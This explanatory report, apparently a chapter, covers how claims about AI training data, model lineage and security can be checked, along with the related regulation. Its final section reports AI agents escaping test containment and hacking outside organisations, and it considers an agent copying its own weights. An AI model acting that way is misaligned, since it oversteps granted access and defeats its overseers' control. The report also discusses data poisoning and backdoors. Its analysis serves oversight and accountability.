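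Some of the lost terms concern safety. The licence for the coding model StarCoder restricts harmful uses, but 314 of the 321 applications with a known licence had dropped it. Licences of this type can prohibit uses such as medical decision-making, so the triage vendor could breach one without having seen it if an intermediary had relabelled the model.

Some models with a definite licence depend on datasets that have none. Most of these cases could be fixed by adding licences to relatively few datasets, since the 10% of unlicensed datasets involved most often account for 89.5% of them. However, adding a licence helps only if the person granting it holds the rights. Books3, for example, circulated under the permissive MIT licence although its books came from a pirate library.

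The chains are also a selective sample, because they include only models whose developers declare the training data. Jewitt and colleagues say it is unclear whether these developers handle licences better or worse than others.

### Following references to the evidence

The ES-Trace scores for coding models rose when Xu and colleagues followed the links in the model cards. They start with a card and its metadata, then collect the papers, dataset cards, code repositories and publisher pages that the card directly refers to. They record who wrote each document and whether the reference was in a machine-readable field or in the running text. A language model then answers five increasingly strict questions about each document and subject. The easiest is whether the document mentions the subject at all, and the hardest is whether it gives something an outsider could verify, such as a link or a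 figure. The language model must quote a passage for every "yes", and the score is the number of consecutive "yes" answers.

The scoring is usable but imperfect. Two people who separately scored 80 items gave the same score 79% of the time, and the language model agreed with them 69% of the time.

Among publishers' own documents, links in machine-readable fields accounted for 86% of the improvement over the model cards alone. Such links make automatic tracing easier because software can follow them without interpreting prose. But they sometimes led to evidence about different models. StarCoder2's 15-billion-parameter version got full marks for emissions from a paper that gives figures only for the two smaller versions. The repositories linked from two older Qwen models now describe Qwen3, a mismatch that links to dated versions of the repositories would have avoided. Code Llama's card reports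 65.3 tonnes of emissions for nine models, while its paper, updated later, reports 228.55 tonnes for 12.

Tracing a model's declared base models can reveal training data that its own dataset field omits. Xu and colleagues found that 17 of the 26 coding models had no dataset listed in that field. Six instruction-tuned models did have datasets listed, but for five of them the list covered only the later stages of training. By following the declared base models back one to three steps, the researchers found pretraining data for four of those five. They could not do this for the fifth, a Granite model whose declared base model was itself.

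### Subcontracted labelling

Xu and colleagues found very little about the people who labelled the data. StarCoder's paper gives an hourly rate of $7.30. The card for HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset, names Scale AI as the labelling company and lists its standards for setting pay, but gives no amount. HelpSteer's card was also the only document with substantial information on working conditions. IBM's two Granite releases scored well on working conditions only because they link to NVIDIA's card.

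The problem is mainly that records are missing. A labelling company has to know whom it paid and what instructions it gave them, and a developer can require the company by contract to pass on a summary of this. The requirement has to cover the company's subcontractors too, since the developer may never deal with them directly.

Some details are lost if nobody asks for them in time. Suppose three nurses label each of the triage vendor's notes, and the contractor delivers only the majority label. The vendor then can't tell a note on which the nurses split two to one from one on which they all agreed. If the contractor deletes the individual answers, the vendor can pay for new labels but can't recover the original disagreement, which might have shown where the assistant would be least reliable.

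### Closed developers

All these counts cover developers who chose to publish something, so they provide little information about companies that offer their models only as a service. In their 2025 study, Jewitt and colleagues could connect closed models to the programs that used them but not to any training data. A closed developer might keep far better or far worse records than the average Hugging Face user, and the low rate at which hobbyists declare parent models is no evidence either way.

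The obstacle may often be that these companies have complete records that outsiders can't see. Better identifiers and automatic logs would help a company's staff trace a fault, but the hospital would learn nothing more unless the company had a reason to share them.

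## Technical tests of whether a disclosure is true

A published list of training data can include data the developer never used, which Shen and colleagues describe as a failure of precision, or omit data the developer did use, which they describe as a failure of recall.

Developers can have reasons to list data they didn't use or to omit data they did. The base-model developer in the hospital's chain might claim a library of medical textbooks to make its model look better informed, or leave out a pirate library to avoid a lawsuit. It might do both, since adding unused text would make the listed total match the size of the training run.

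Omissions are harder to catch because a tester has to guess what is missing. One reliable detection proves that a list is incomplete, but the list may still have gaps even if many searches find nothing.

### Membership inference

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced membership inference and tested it on classifiers built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services. One of the datasets contained hospital discharge records, and being in such a dataset can itself reveal something private.

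For language models, the simplest test uses the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts a text $x$ of $n$ tokens:

$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}) .$$

A model usually has a slightly lower loss on text it trained on than on other text. But *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that some text is easy for any model to predict. A test based on loss alone therefore raises many false alarms. A standard consent form will have a low loss whether or not the model has seen it, and a nurse's private shorthand will have a high one.

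Better tests subtract the difficulty of the text. The tester finds or trains a reference model that never saw $x$ and computes

$$S(x) = L_{\text{reference}}(x) - L_{\text{target}}(x) .$$

A high score means the target model predicts the text better than expected for text of that difficulty. The strongest tests use many reference models, some trained on the text and some not.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models to find out how well such a test can work. The models had between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, and each attack used 128 reference models. The team measured success by the chance that a randomly chosen item from the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen one outside it, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. When they trained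 models in the usual way, with 20 tokens per parameter and one pass through the data, the best result was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The result for the largest model was 0.553.

Repeating the training data made detection easier. On a model of 44 million parameters, the test scored 0.620 after one pass through the data and 0.744 after two passes through half as much data. But even the test's most confident answers were often wrong. Half of the candidate texts for one model were in its training data, and 713 of the 1,000 highest-scoring texts were. Hayes and colleagues could not get the model to reproduce any of those 713 with meaningful probability. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success, so a model's failure to reproduce a text is very weak evidence that the text was not in its training data.

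These figures are roughly an upper limit for outsiders, who can't train 128 copies of a commercial model. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) approached that limit differently, by repeating a real training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with a billion parameters. The Allen Institute for AI had published the training data and its order. Banaei and colleagues matched documents in 7,814 pairs by source, length and difficulty, randomly chose one from each pair, and reran the stage with the chosen documents swapped in. The institute's own model was then a nearly perfect reference, because it had trained on the same text apart from the swaps.

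The test caught 3.8% of the documents that the model had seen once, using a cutoff that flagged 1% of unused documents. Without a reference model, no method caught more than 1.6%. For scientific papers, detection rose from 6% after one exposure to 41% after four and 79% after eight, though the figures for repeated papers come from only about 100 pairs each. Membership inference therefore works best on text that is widely copied online, and is least able to detect the obscure pages that someone worried about poisoning would most want to find.

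Timing also matters, because papers and pages that the model saw early in the stage had lost at least 79% of their peak effect by the end. Post-training left 89% of the average effect, so a tester could in principle examine a finished assistant. But the tester needs the model's probability for each token, which the hospital could get from an open-weight model but often can't get from a paid service.

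The share of flags that are correct also depends on how many of the tested documents were used in training. When a test flags 3.8% of used documents and 1% of unused ones, 79% of its flags are correct if half the documents were used, but fewer than 1% are correct if only one in 500 was used.

### The unknown false-alarm rate

In court, a publisher would have to show that the test rarely flags articles the developer did not use. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that nobody can show this for a commercial model. The direct method is to retrain the model many times without the article and count how often the test still flags it, but outsiders don't have the rest of the training data or the money to do this.

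They can instead run the test on other text that the developer certainly didn't use, and hope that the rate carries over. Suppose a test flags 10% of used items and 1% of unused ones, and a publisher runs it on 1,000 articles. It should expect about 100 flags if the developer used them all and about 10 if the developer used none. If the articles are independent, the standard deviation in the second case is

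$$\sqrt{1000 \times 0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 3.1 .$$

A count of 100 would then be 29 standard deviations above the count expected for an innocent developer, so a test that is nearly useless on one article appears to give overwhelming evidence when applied to a thousand.

That conclusion, however, depends on the 1% false-alarm rate being right for these articles. If other websites often quote and summarise this publisher, a model trained on those websites could be flagged for articles it never trained on. Suppose the true false-alarm rate for these articles is 10%. A developer that used none of them should then expect 100 flags, the same number that seemed to prove it had. Testing more articles makes the mistake worse. With 10,000 articles, the same developer would get about 1,000 flags, which would appear to be 90 standard deviations more than expected at a 1% rate.

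In one analysis by Banaei and colleagues, a cutoff calculated with the textbook formula to flag 1% of unused documents flagged 48% of them, because training on similar documents had also changed the model's predictions for the unused ones. Training on other scientific papers raised the average log-probability per token of papers the model had never seen by 0.042. Including a paper in the training data raised that paper's average by only another 0.023.

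The flags may also not be independent. Suppose the 1,000 articles come from 20 columns of 50 articles, and each column's boilerplate causes the test to flag either all of its articles or none. An innocent developer would then get 100 or more flags about once in 60 tests, even if the 1% false-positive rate is correct. That result might justify an inspection, but it is much weaker evidence than the 29 standard deviations calculated by assuming independence.

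Testers usually take text known to be unused from articles published after the model's training data ends. These articles mention newer events, so a test may only be detecting their dates. Banaei and colleagues cite work in which classifiers that did not use the model outperformed published membership tests on several such benchmarks. Comparing articles from just before and just after the cutoff date reduces this problem, but Zhang and colleagues note that the developer may have copied the publisher's site long before that date, in which case the training data would contain none of the articles from just before the cutoff.

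Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that these attacks often flagged unused items that closely resembled training items. A developer accused of training on an item could respond by demonstrating this to a judge.

Zhang and colleagues are right about the standard of proof, although "impossible" is too strong for open models. Banaei and colleagues found that a reference model trained on the same data in a different order did almost as well as their nearly perfect one. The objection mostly holds for closed models, but a regulator could still use a high count to decide which developer to inspect, because that decision requires less certainty than a verdict.

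### Dataset inference

Dataset inference combines weak evidence from many documents and compares it with the same evidence from documents the owner held back. This comparison replaces the borrowed 1% with a rate measured on supposedly equivalent text. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the used document gained more than its unused partner in 85% of pairs. One pair proves little, but 13 were enough to detect use of a collection 80% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate. The test needed 87 pairs when it used a more realistic reference, the published model from just before the training stage.

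Those pairs came from coin flips, and real owners seldom have anything equivalent. Earlier proposals involved comparing a published article with its unpublished drafts. But a final version is usually more polished than a draft, and a model may predict polished text better even if it was trained on neither.

Zhang and colleagues point out that even a perfectly random choice of what to hold back doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because publishing a text changes the rest of the web. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter", and a developer removed every page of the books from its training data. The model would still assign a higher probability to the published text than to a version starring Leo Osborne, because it was trained on reviews, encyclopaedia entries and fan sites about the published books.

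This matters less for obscure material. The publisher of the practice triage cases could write 200, post a random 100 online and keep the others private. If a base model consistently did better on the posted cases than on the private ones, the vendor could be fairly confident that the posted cases, or close copies, had reached the training data. It would then know not to trust the assistant's performance on them. The publisher has to make this split before posting any cases and keep the other half private.

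### Planted markers

An owner can also add something to the text that has no reason to appear anywhere else. Suppose a medical publisher draws a random nine-digit number and hides it in an article's web page. Later it asks how probable the model considers that number compared with all the other numbers it might have drawn. If the model has not seen the number, the true one is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. With $N$ possible markers, and a rule that counts only the top $k$ places as a detection, Zhang and colleagues show that

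$$\text{false-alarm rate} \le \frac{k}{N} .$$

This answers their own objection because the randomness comes from the publisher's draw, so nobody has to know how the model would have behaved after different training. The draw must be random and come before training. A sceptical judge would also want evidence that the publisher didn't choose the number after looking at the model. A dated hash of the number could provide that evidence.

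A model trained on a marked page may show no trace of the marker. Software that extracts readable text from web pages may discard hidden strings, and a filter may remove anything that looks like gibberish. Even if the marker survives, the model may not memorize a string that appears only once in its training data. A missing marker is therefore weak evidence that the developer did not use the page. Markers also cannot detect the use of text that developers copied before the markers were added. But a publisher that licenses its archive could give each customer a different marker to help identify whose copy was used to train a model.

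Watermarks spread the marker through the wording. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and software produces text that favours the green ones. A model trained on this text tends to use more green tokens than chance would produce. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a passage with 28 green tokens, where chance would produce about nine. The probability of this happening by chance is around $7 \times 10^{-14}$.

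They report that detection can work with high confidence when as little as 5% of the training text is watermarked. That is a small share of a fine-tuning set but an enormous share of a pretraining corpus, so watermarks seem better suited to catching distillation, a use Shen and colleagues suggest. In the hospital's chain, the owner of the closed model could watermark the model's answers and test whether the base model had learned from them. The hospital would need the key to run the test itself.

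### What "included in the data" means

The most intuitive test is to give a model the start of a passage and see whether it supplies the rest. Zhang and colleagues accept long, distinctive completions as sound evidence that the model was trained on the passage, because such completions are very unlikely to occur by chance. But *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model can complete a passage word for word without having been explicitly trained on it.

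Researchers trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens. They then collected 50-token passages whose second half a model produced exactly when given the first. The model with 1.6 billion parameters yielded about 152,000 of these passages. The researchers deleted every exact copy of them from the data and trained new models from scratch, which still completed up to 40% of the passages word for word. That figure fell to about 1% when they deleted every passage in the data that shared five or more consecutive tokens with one of the collected passages.

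Liu and colleagues searched the data for a random selection of the passages that the models could still complete after exact filtering. They found near-duplicates of each one that the filter had missed. Under the strictest filter, the passages that the models could still complete were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment on OLMo-2-1B and found that software licences and other boilerplate were especially common among the passages the model could complete. Completing a distinctive passage therefore shows that a model has probably seen something very close to it, but not that a particular document was in the data or which website the text came from.

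Liu and colleagues took recent texts that were very unlikely to be in their models' training data, including part of a news article, and made up to 2,000 scrambled versions of each. In one method, they replaced about half the tokens with random ones. After fine-tuning on scrambled versions of one text, a model with only half a billion parameters could reproduce that text, even though the fine-tuning data did not need to contain any two consecutive tokens from it. A dishonest developer could do the same with the questions from a medical exam and then truthfully report that its training data contained no run of words from the exam.

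Developers use different definitions of a leaked test question. According to Liu and colleagues, GPT-4's developer looked for shared strings of 50 characters, while Llama 3's looked for eight shared tokens. The same question could count as leaked under one rule and clean under the other. Shen and colleagues give the example of an inspector who searches a developer's data by typing phrases into a search box. That search would miss misspellings, paraphrases and translations.

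No single definition of "included" suits every purpose. Someone investigating a poisoning incident needs to know whether the training data contained a specific version of a page, while a copyright owner also cares about near-copies. For test scores, paraphrased questions matter as much as exact ones. An answer of "not included" is therefore of little use unless the developer explains how close a match it looked for.

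### Testing lineage

Claims about parent models are easier to test than claims about data, because a derived model starts from its parent's weights and fine-tuning usually changes them only a little. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) presents a test of whether two models started from independent random weights. The tester makes many altered copies of one model, for instance by shuffling the arbitrary order of the units inside a layer. If the two models were unrelated, each copy would have been as likely to arise as the original. The original would then have a one in 1,000 chance of being more similar to the other model than all of 999 copies.

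This false-alarm rate, unlike the 1% in the publisher's case, is exact under the test's assumptions, whatever data either model trained on. A tester who compares the vendor's model with 1,000 unrelated candidates at that threshold should still expect about one false match. The guarantee doesn't cover missed relationships, although the tests still worked after fine-tuning on many tokens.

A developer could try to disguise a model by rearranging its weights or changing its architecture, which defeats the exact tests. *Independence Tests for Language Models* offers another test for such cases. It could identify which parts of Llama 3.2-3B came from the larger Llama 3.1-8B, and it still worked after individual layers were retrained.

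Outsiders don't have the weights of closed products such as Cursor's Composer 2, so *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) compares only outputs. The tester sends the same prompts to the suspected child model, its suspected parent and a set of unrelated control models, then counts how often the parent's output and each control's output match the child's. Suppose Composer 2 gave the same next word as Kimi K2.5 on 40% of prompts. That would be good evidence of a link if the controls matched Composer 2 on 15 to 20% of prompts, but almost worthless if they matched it on 38%.

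This test's false-alarm rate depends on the controls, so a version of Zhang and colleagues' objection applies here too. Two unrelated coding models may agree unusually often because both were trained on the same synthetic exercises. Unless some of the controls were also trained on those exercises, the tester could mistake shared data for shared ancestry.

Weight tests cannot detect distillation. The hospital's base model started from its own random weights and learned from the closed model's answers, so a weight comparison would correctly classify the two as independent. The same test would readily link the vendor's model to the base model. Comparing outputs might detect the distillation, but could not easily distinguish it from other causes of similar answers.

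### Training transcripts

All these tests rely on traces found after the fact, but a developer that cooperates from the start can leave much better evidence. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the developer save a training transcript containing the data, code, settings and a series of intermediate checkpoints. An auditor then checks whether that data could have produced those checkpoints.

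A forger could otherwise work backwards, by choosing starting weights close to the finished model or designing data that pushes the weights in the right direction. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues calculate the random seed from the data itself:

$$s = H\big(H(d_1)\,\Vert\,H(d_2)\,\Vert\cdots\Vert\,H(d_a)\,\Vert\,r\big) .$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, $d_1$ to $d_a$ are the training items, $\Vert$ joins strings end to end, and $r$ is a short random number the developer picks. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character of one document produces a completely different order, which would no longer match the checkpoints. This effectively commits the developer to its dataset before training begins.

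The auditor next tests whether the model was trained on the batches of text the developer claims. A model's loss on a batch drops just after training on it and then drifts back up, so the drop is missing if the developer skipped that batch. Choi and colleagues could distinguish honest training from runs that secretly skipped as little as 5% of a segment's data. They sampled only 1% of the text, and they estimate that these checks require 1.3% of the computing used for training.

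Unlisted data leaves no such gap, so the auditor has to rerun part of the training with the declared data and compare the resulting weights with the saved ones. In the main experiment, which trained a model of 124 million parameters in 18 segments, this exposed a segment with 5% extra data of a different kind. Reruns take a lot of computing, so an auditor has to choose which segments to check. If half of the 18 segments contained extra data and every rerun of such a segment exposed it, rerunning three segments at random would catch the developer about 90% of the time. If only one segment contained extra data, the chance would be one in six, unless an unusually large jump in the weights helped the auditor pick that segment.

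Choi and colleagues say that their method would miss small additions and therefore can't yet detect backdoors or copyright violations. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiments would be far too few for it to detect. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to make assistants, but the method excludes it because the model generates the data during training, so nobody can commit to the data beforehand. The largest model Choi and colleagues tested had a billion parameters. The auditor also needs hardware similar to the developer's and access to nearly everything the developer would rather keep secret.

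### Zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. The developer first publishes a commitment to its data and weights, which hides them but prevents later changes. It then proves that each training step followed from the committed data and weights. A complete proof would show whether the developer had left anything out, because a training step on unlisted text would make the proof fail.

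The problem with proofs of training is the amount of computation they require. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compiles figures for several systems and adds its own. *VeriLoRA* (2025) describes earlier proofs of full training for image models with at most tens of millions of parameters. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) treats fine-tuning with small add-ons as the natural place to start, since the large base model stays fixed, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) gives timings for this.

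| What the proof covers | Model | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| One full training step on committed data | Image classifier, 10.1 million parameters | 882 seconds |
| One full training step on committed data | Image classifier, 3.5 million parameters | 328 seconds |
| Training that adds a promised amount of privacy noise | Simple classifier, 41,000 parameters | 100 hours |
| One fine-tuning step on a committed dataset | Small add-on to a language model | 17 to 31 seconds |
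| A finished model's score on chosen text | Language models, 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 41 to 59 seconds |
| A finished model's score on chosen text | Language model, 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds |

The triage vendor could plausibly produce the fine-tuning proof. At 2,048 tokens a step, 10,000 steps cover about 20 million tokens, enough for its 60,000 notes if they average 340 tokens each. Proving those steps one after another would take between two and four days, and anyone could then check the final proof in a fraction of a second. Proving pretraining is impractical. Even at the speed of the add-on proof, a single machine would need about 3,900 years to cover the 15.1 trillion tokens behind the K2 Team's largest model, and proving full training takes far more computation per step.

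The proofs in the last two rows do not verify what a model was trained on. The developer commits to its weights, the auditor then picks some text, and the developer proves how well the committed model predicts it. Liang and colleagues calculated the times in those rows by adding up measurements of the main components, so a complete proof could take longer. The hospital could still use the method to score a vendor's model on fresh triage cases. If it chose the cases after the vendor had committed to a model, neither leaked questions nor a substituted model could inflate the score. An auditor could also use the method to obtain a trustworthy loss for a membership test on a closed model, but the test would remain as weak as before.

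A proof of fine-tuning has the same limits as AIBoMGen's records. It begins with the base model and can't show whether the dataset contained planted documents. It also can't show that the notes came from the clinics the vendor names.

Secure hardware avoids most of the computation needed to produce a zero-knowledge proof. A chip with a protected area runs the ordinary training code and signs an attestation of which code and data it loaded. Outsiders must trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken the protection, whereas a zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics. Neither approach can be added to a model after training.

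### Matching tests to claims

No test of a model can check statements about consent or pay, so Shen and colleagues expect that challenges to such statements may have to come from the people concerned.

| Claim | Test | Access needed | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We did not train on this document" | Membership inference | Token probabilities and a close reference model | Poor for text seen once, better for text seen many times |
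| "We did not use this collection" | Dataset inference | The same, plus comparable text that the owner held back | Good if the owner chose the held-back text at random beforehand, otherwise doubtful |
| "We did not copy this site" | Random markers planted before the crawl | Token probabilities for the marker | Known false-alarm rate, but many possible misses |
| "This passage was not in our data" | Asking the model to complete it | Ordinary answers | Strong evidence of a near-copy if the passage is long and distinctive; silence means little |
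| "We did not build on that model" | Comparing weights | Both sets of weights | Known false-alarm rate for undisguised models; misses distillation |
| "We did not build on that model" (closed product) | Comparing outputs | Answers from both models and from controls | Depends on how well the controls match |
| "We used everything we listed" | Transcript and memory checks | Data, code and checkpoints | Good in experiments with up to a billion parameters |
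| "We used nothing else" | Rerunning segments of training | The same, plus similar hardware | Catches large additions, misses small ones |
| "We fine-tuned only on this dataset" | Zero-knowledge proof | The proof and the commitments | Very strong, but practical only for small add-ons |
| "Contributors agreed and we paid them fairly" | None that uses the model | Contracts, payment records and complaints | Depends on the records and on who comes forward |

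## Disclosure of security practices

A developer could pass every one of those tests and still have its weights stolen the next day. Outsiders can learn almost nothing from the model itself about who can copy or change it, so they have to rely on what the developer publishes, tells regulators and lets inspectors see.

### What a thief or saboteur could do

| What attackers might reach | If they copy it | If they change it |
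|---|---|---|
| Weights | They can run the model without the owner's monitoring or restrictions | They can insert false facts or a backdoor |
| Training data | They may obtain private records and learn which sources to poison | They can poison the next model |
| Training code and research know-how | A rival or a hostile state can catch up faster | They can quietly switch off a safety filter |
| Build pipeline (the automated tools that package and release a model) | They may find keys to other systems | Every customer receives the altered version, perhaps with a valid signature |

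The hospital has little reason to worry about theft of its base model, since anyone can already download the weights. Tampering is a concern, though, because an altered copy would go straight into the triage assistant. Theft of the vendor's fine-tuned weights is also a concern, because they were trained on patients' notes and a thief might be able to extract some of those notes.

For the most capable closed models, theft is the greater public danger. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), concentrates on the weights because they are the product of all the money, data, computing power and expertise that go into training a leading model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use a stolen model, someone with the weights needs only its architecture, which they might infer from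 the weights, and enough computing power to run it. Nobody would be monitoring their requests. RAND put the running cost below $0.005 per thousand tokens, so $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

This has already happened on a smaller scale. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports on a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

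Weights are also easier to guard than most of the other assets because they are large. Suppose a model takes up two terabytes and the developer's data centre limits transfers to unapproved destinations to one megabyte per second. Copying the model would take about 23 days, which gives the developer a chance to notice. A thief who first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size would still need almost six days. The limit does not protect copies kept elsewhere. According to *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though the speaker expects developers to increasingly confine them to data centres.

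Know-how is much harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that a valuable technique can fit into a few lines of code or a brief conversation. Training data is also hard to contain, because developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers and so never had exclusive control of it.

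### RAND's five security levels

"We take security seriously" is impossible to check or compare. RAND's answer was a scale based on which attackers a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | The routine operations of leading state hacking agencies |
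| SL5 | The same kind of agency when the theft is a top priority |

The main attraction of this scale is that a buyer who knows nothing about networks can understand it. RAND argues that when a company's failure could harm people outside it, policymakers need a shared understanding of how much protection its measures give. Otherwise, one security team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences far beyond the company.

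The levels draw on a catalogue of ways to steal weights. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, gives the number as 38. RAND's team generally looked for evidence that someone had used each method in a real attack. It also included some newer methods that most of the experts who commented thought likely, and a few that several experts vouched for without public evidence. The team then asked experts how feasible each method would be for each class of attacker, and published rounded averages.

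The levels are therefore informed judgements, and nobody has measured how often companies at SL3 suffer theft. RAND interviewed 32 experts, at least 18 of whom worked or had worked at leading AI companies. Most commented on only a minority of the attack methods, and they sometimes disagreed significantly. The levels seem good enough for roughly comparing companies, but not for treating SL3 as a guarantee.

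A bigger limitation for a supply chain is that the scale covers only theft, copying and mimicry of the weights. RAND explicitly excludes the integrity of the model (whether someone has altered it) and the confidentiality of training data and code. Many of the same controls would help protect these too. But a developer could truthfully report SL4 while taking its training text from web pages that anyone can edit, and an attacker could plant 250 documents there without getting past any of those controls.

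The highest level is also not always the right one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply a similar five-level scale to know-how. The lowest two levels mostly extend ordinary good practice in large companies. The top two could require isolated buildings, intensive staff vetting, and restrictions on remote work and travel, and some measures might need government help and years of preparation. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt at detailed requirements for the top level, argues that AI data centres need their own standards that still let people work productively. If a developer claimed next month to have reached SL5, the claim would be very doubtful.

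### What the law requires, and who sees it

Three sets of rules now cover the security of the most capable models, but none applies to the triage vendor, which is far too small.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Security chapter of the EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | A voluntary way to meet a binding duty, which the AI Office has been able to enforce since August 2026 |
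| What the public gets | A framework that covers the security of unreleased weights, with redactions | Much the same | A summary, where it helps to assess or reduce serious risks |
| What the authorities get | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports | The full framework, a report on each model, and incident reports |
| Deadline for reporting | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Five days for a serious security breach |

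SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. Including modification extends the requirement to tampering, which RAND's scale leaves out. However, the statute sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer could comply by accurately describing a weak system.

Developers may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify what they removed, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risks. This prohibition gives a published security claim some legal weight that the same claim on a corporate blog might lack.

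California's rule on incidents is narrow. The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident if it results in death or injury. Until someone is harmed, the developer apparently does not have to report the theft on that ground, although a warning would be most useful before any harm occurs. The EU code expressly treats the loss of weights as a reportable security breach.

New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's law. Besides the shorter deadline, New York's law adds an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

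The EU code is more specific, requiring a developer that signs it to define a "security goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders, as well as outsiders who don't work for a state. The code lists measures for reaching the goal, such as a register of every device that holds the weights, independent security reviews, and checks of training data for signs of tampering. Developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they meet the AI Act's requirement for adequate cybersecurity.

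The public sees less of developers' security practices than the regulator does. The AI Office receives the full account, including important details left out of public versions, and the European Commission requires developers to submit documents through a confidential channel called EU SEND. Californians can read the developer's own framework with some passages removed, while Europeans may get only a summary.

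### Escaped agents and the Commission's requests

In the summer of 2026 several developers' models broke into other organisations' computers. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Meta's models were also involved in hacking incidents, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

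In the two cases Constantin describes, the developers could not keep a model inside the environment they had built for it, but nobody stole weights. The same barriers also have to prevent theft, though, and an agent that can get out might be able to take a copy of its own weights. The attack on Hugging Face should also worry people further down the supply chain, because the company hosts the files that vendors like the hospital's download. An intruder able to alter those files could tamper with many products at once.

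On 26 August the European Commission used its new powers under the AI Act for the first time, asking AI developers for details of their security practices. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers protect their models and the buildings that house them, so that neither people nor AI can steal a model. It also asked how much access developers give to outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of released models.

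Borak reports that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests about safety, security or training. Euractiv's account suggests that most were not asked about security. Euractiv links that figure to questions about copyright, and reports that the security questions went to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen would not name them, and said the Commission had left out some companies because it was already in close contact with them.

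The companies must answer the Commission's requests. If one ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then impose a fine. The law firm WSGR notes that inaccurate answers can also lead to fines, so developers have more reason to be careful in these answers than in a press release. The Commission can also examine a model directly. The rules for this, in force since 10 August and reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, cover how developers must provide access, how the Commission appoints independent experts, and how it protects confidential information.

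By September the Commission was blunter. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier telling developers to "get their house in order" and adding that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. It then requested information about the escapes themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to Constantin's summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

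The Commission confirmed these requests in November. *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published by the European Commission, records that the Commission's panel of independent scientists contributed questions. The Commission asked both companies about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether this had affected the EU, and what they had changed in their risk assessments and security practices. Asking for all instances is sensible because some may not be public. The answers also give the Commission something to compare with later leaks, complaints or whistleblowers' reports.

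Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these cases. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the OpenAI agent escaped from a testing environment. If the exemption covers such incidents, the security duty would begin only when a developer releases a model, leaving out the newer, unreleased models that thieves would probably prefer. The Commission would presumably answer that hacking third parties is not internal research, even when a developer does it to test a model. California avoided part of this problem by including the word "unreleased" in its statute.

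### What four developers have published

Leading developers had published security commitments before any of these laws took effect. The comparison below uses documents from 2025. Developers revise these documents often (Anthropic rewrote its wider safety policy in February 2026), so the comparison is a better guide to how disclosure styles differ than to any developer's current defences.

| Developer | Attackers named | Controls named | Outside testing |
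|---|---|---|---|
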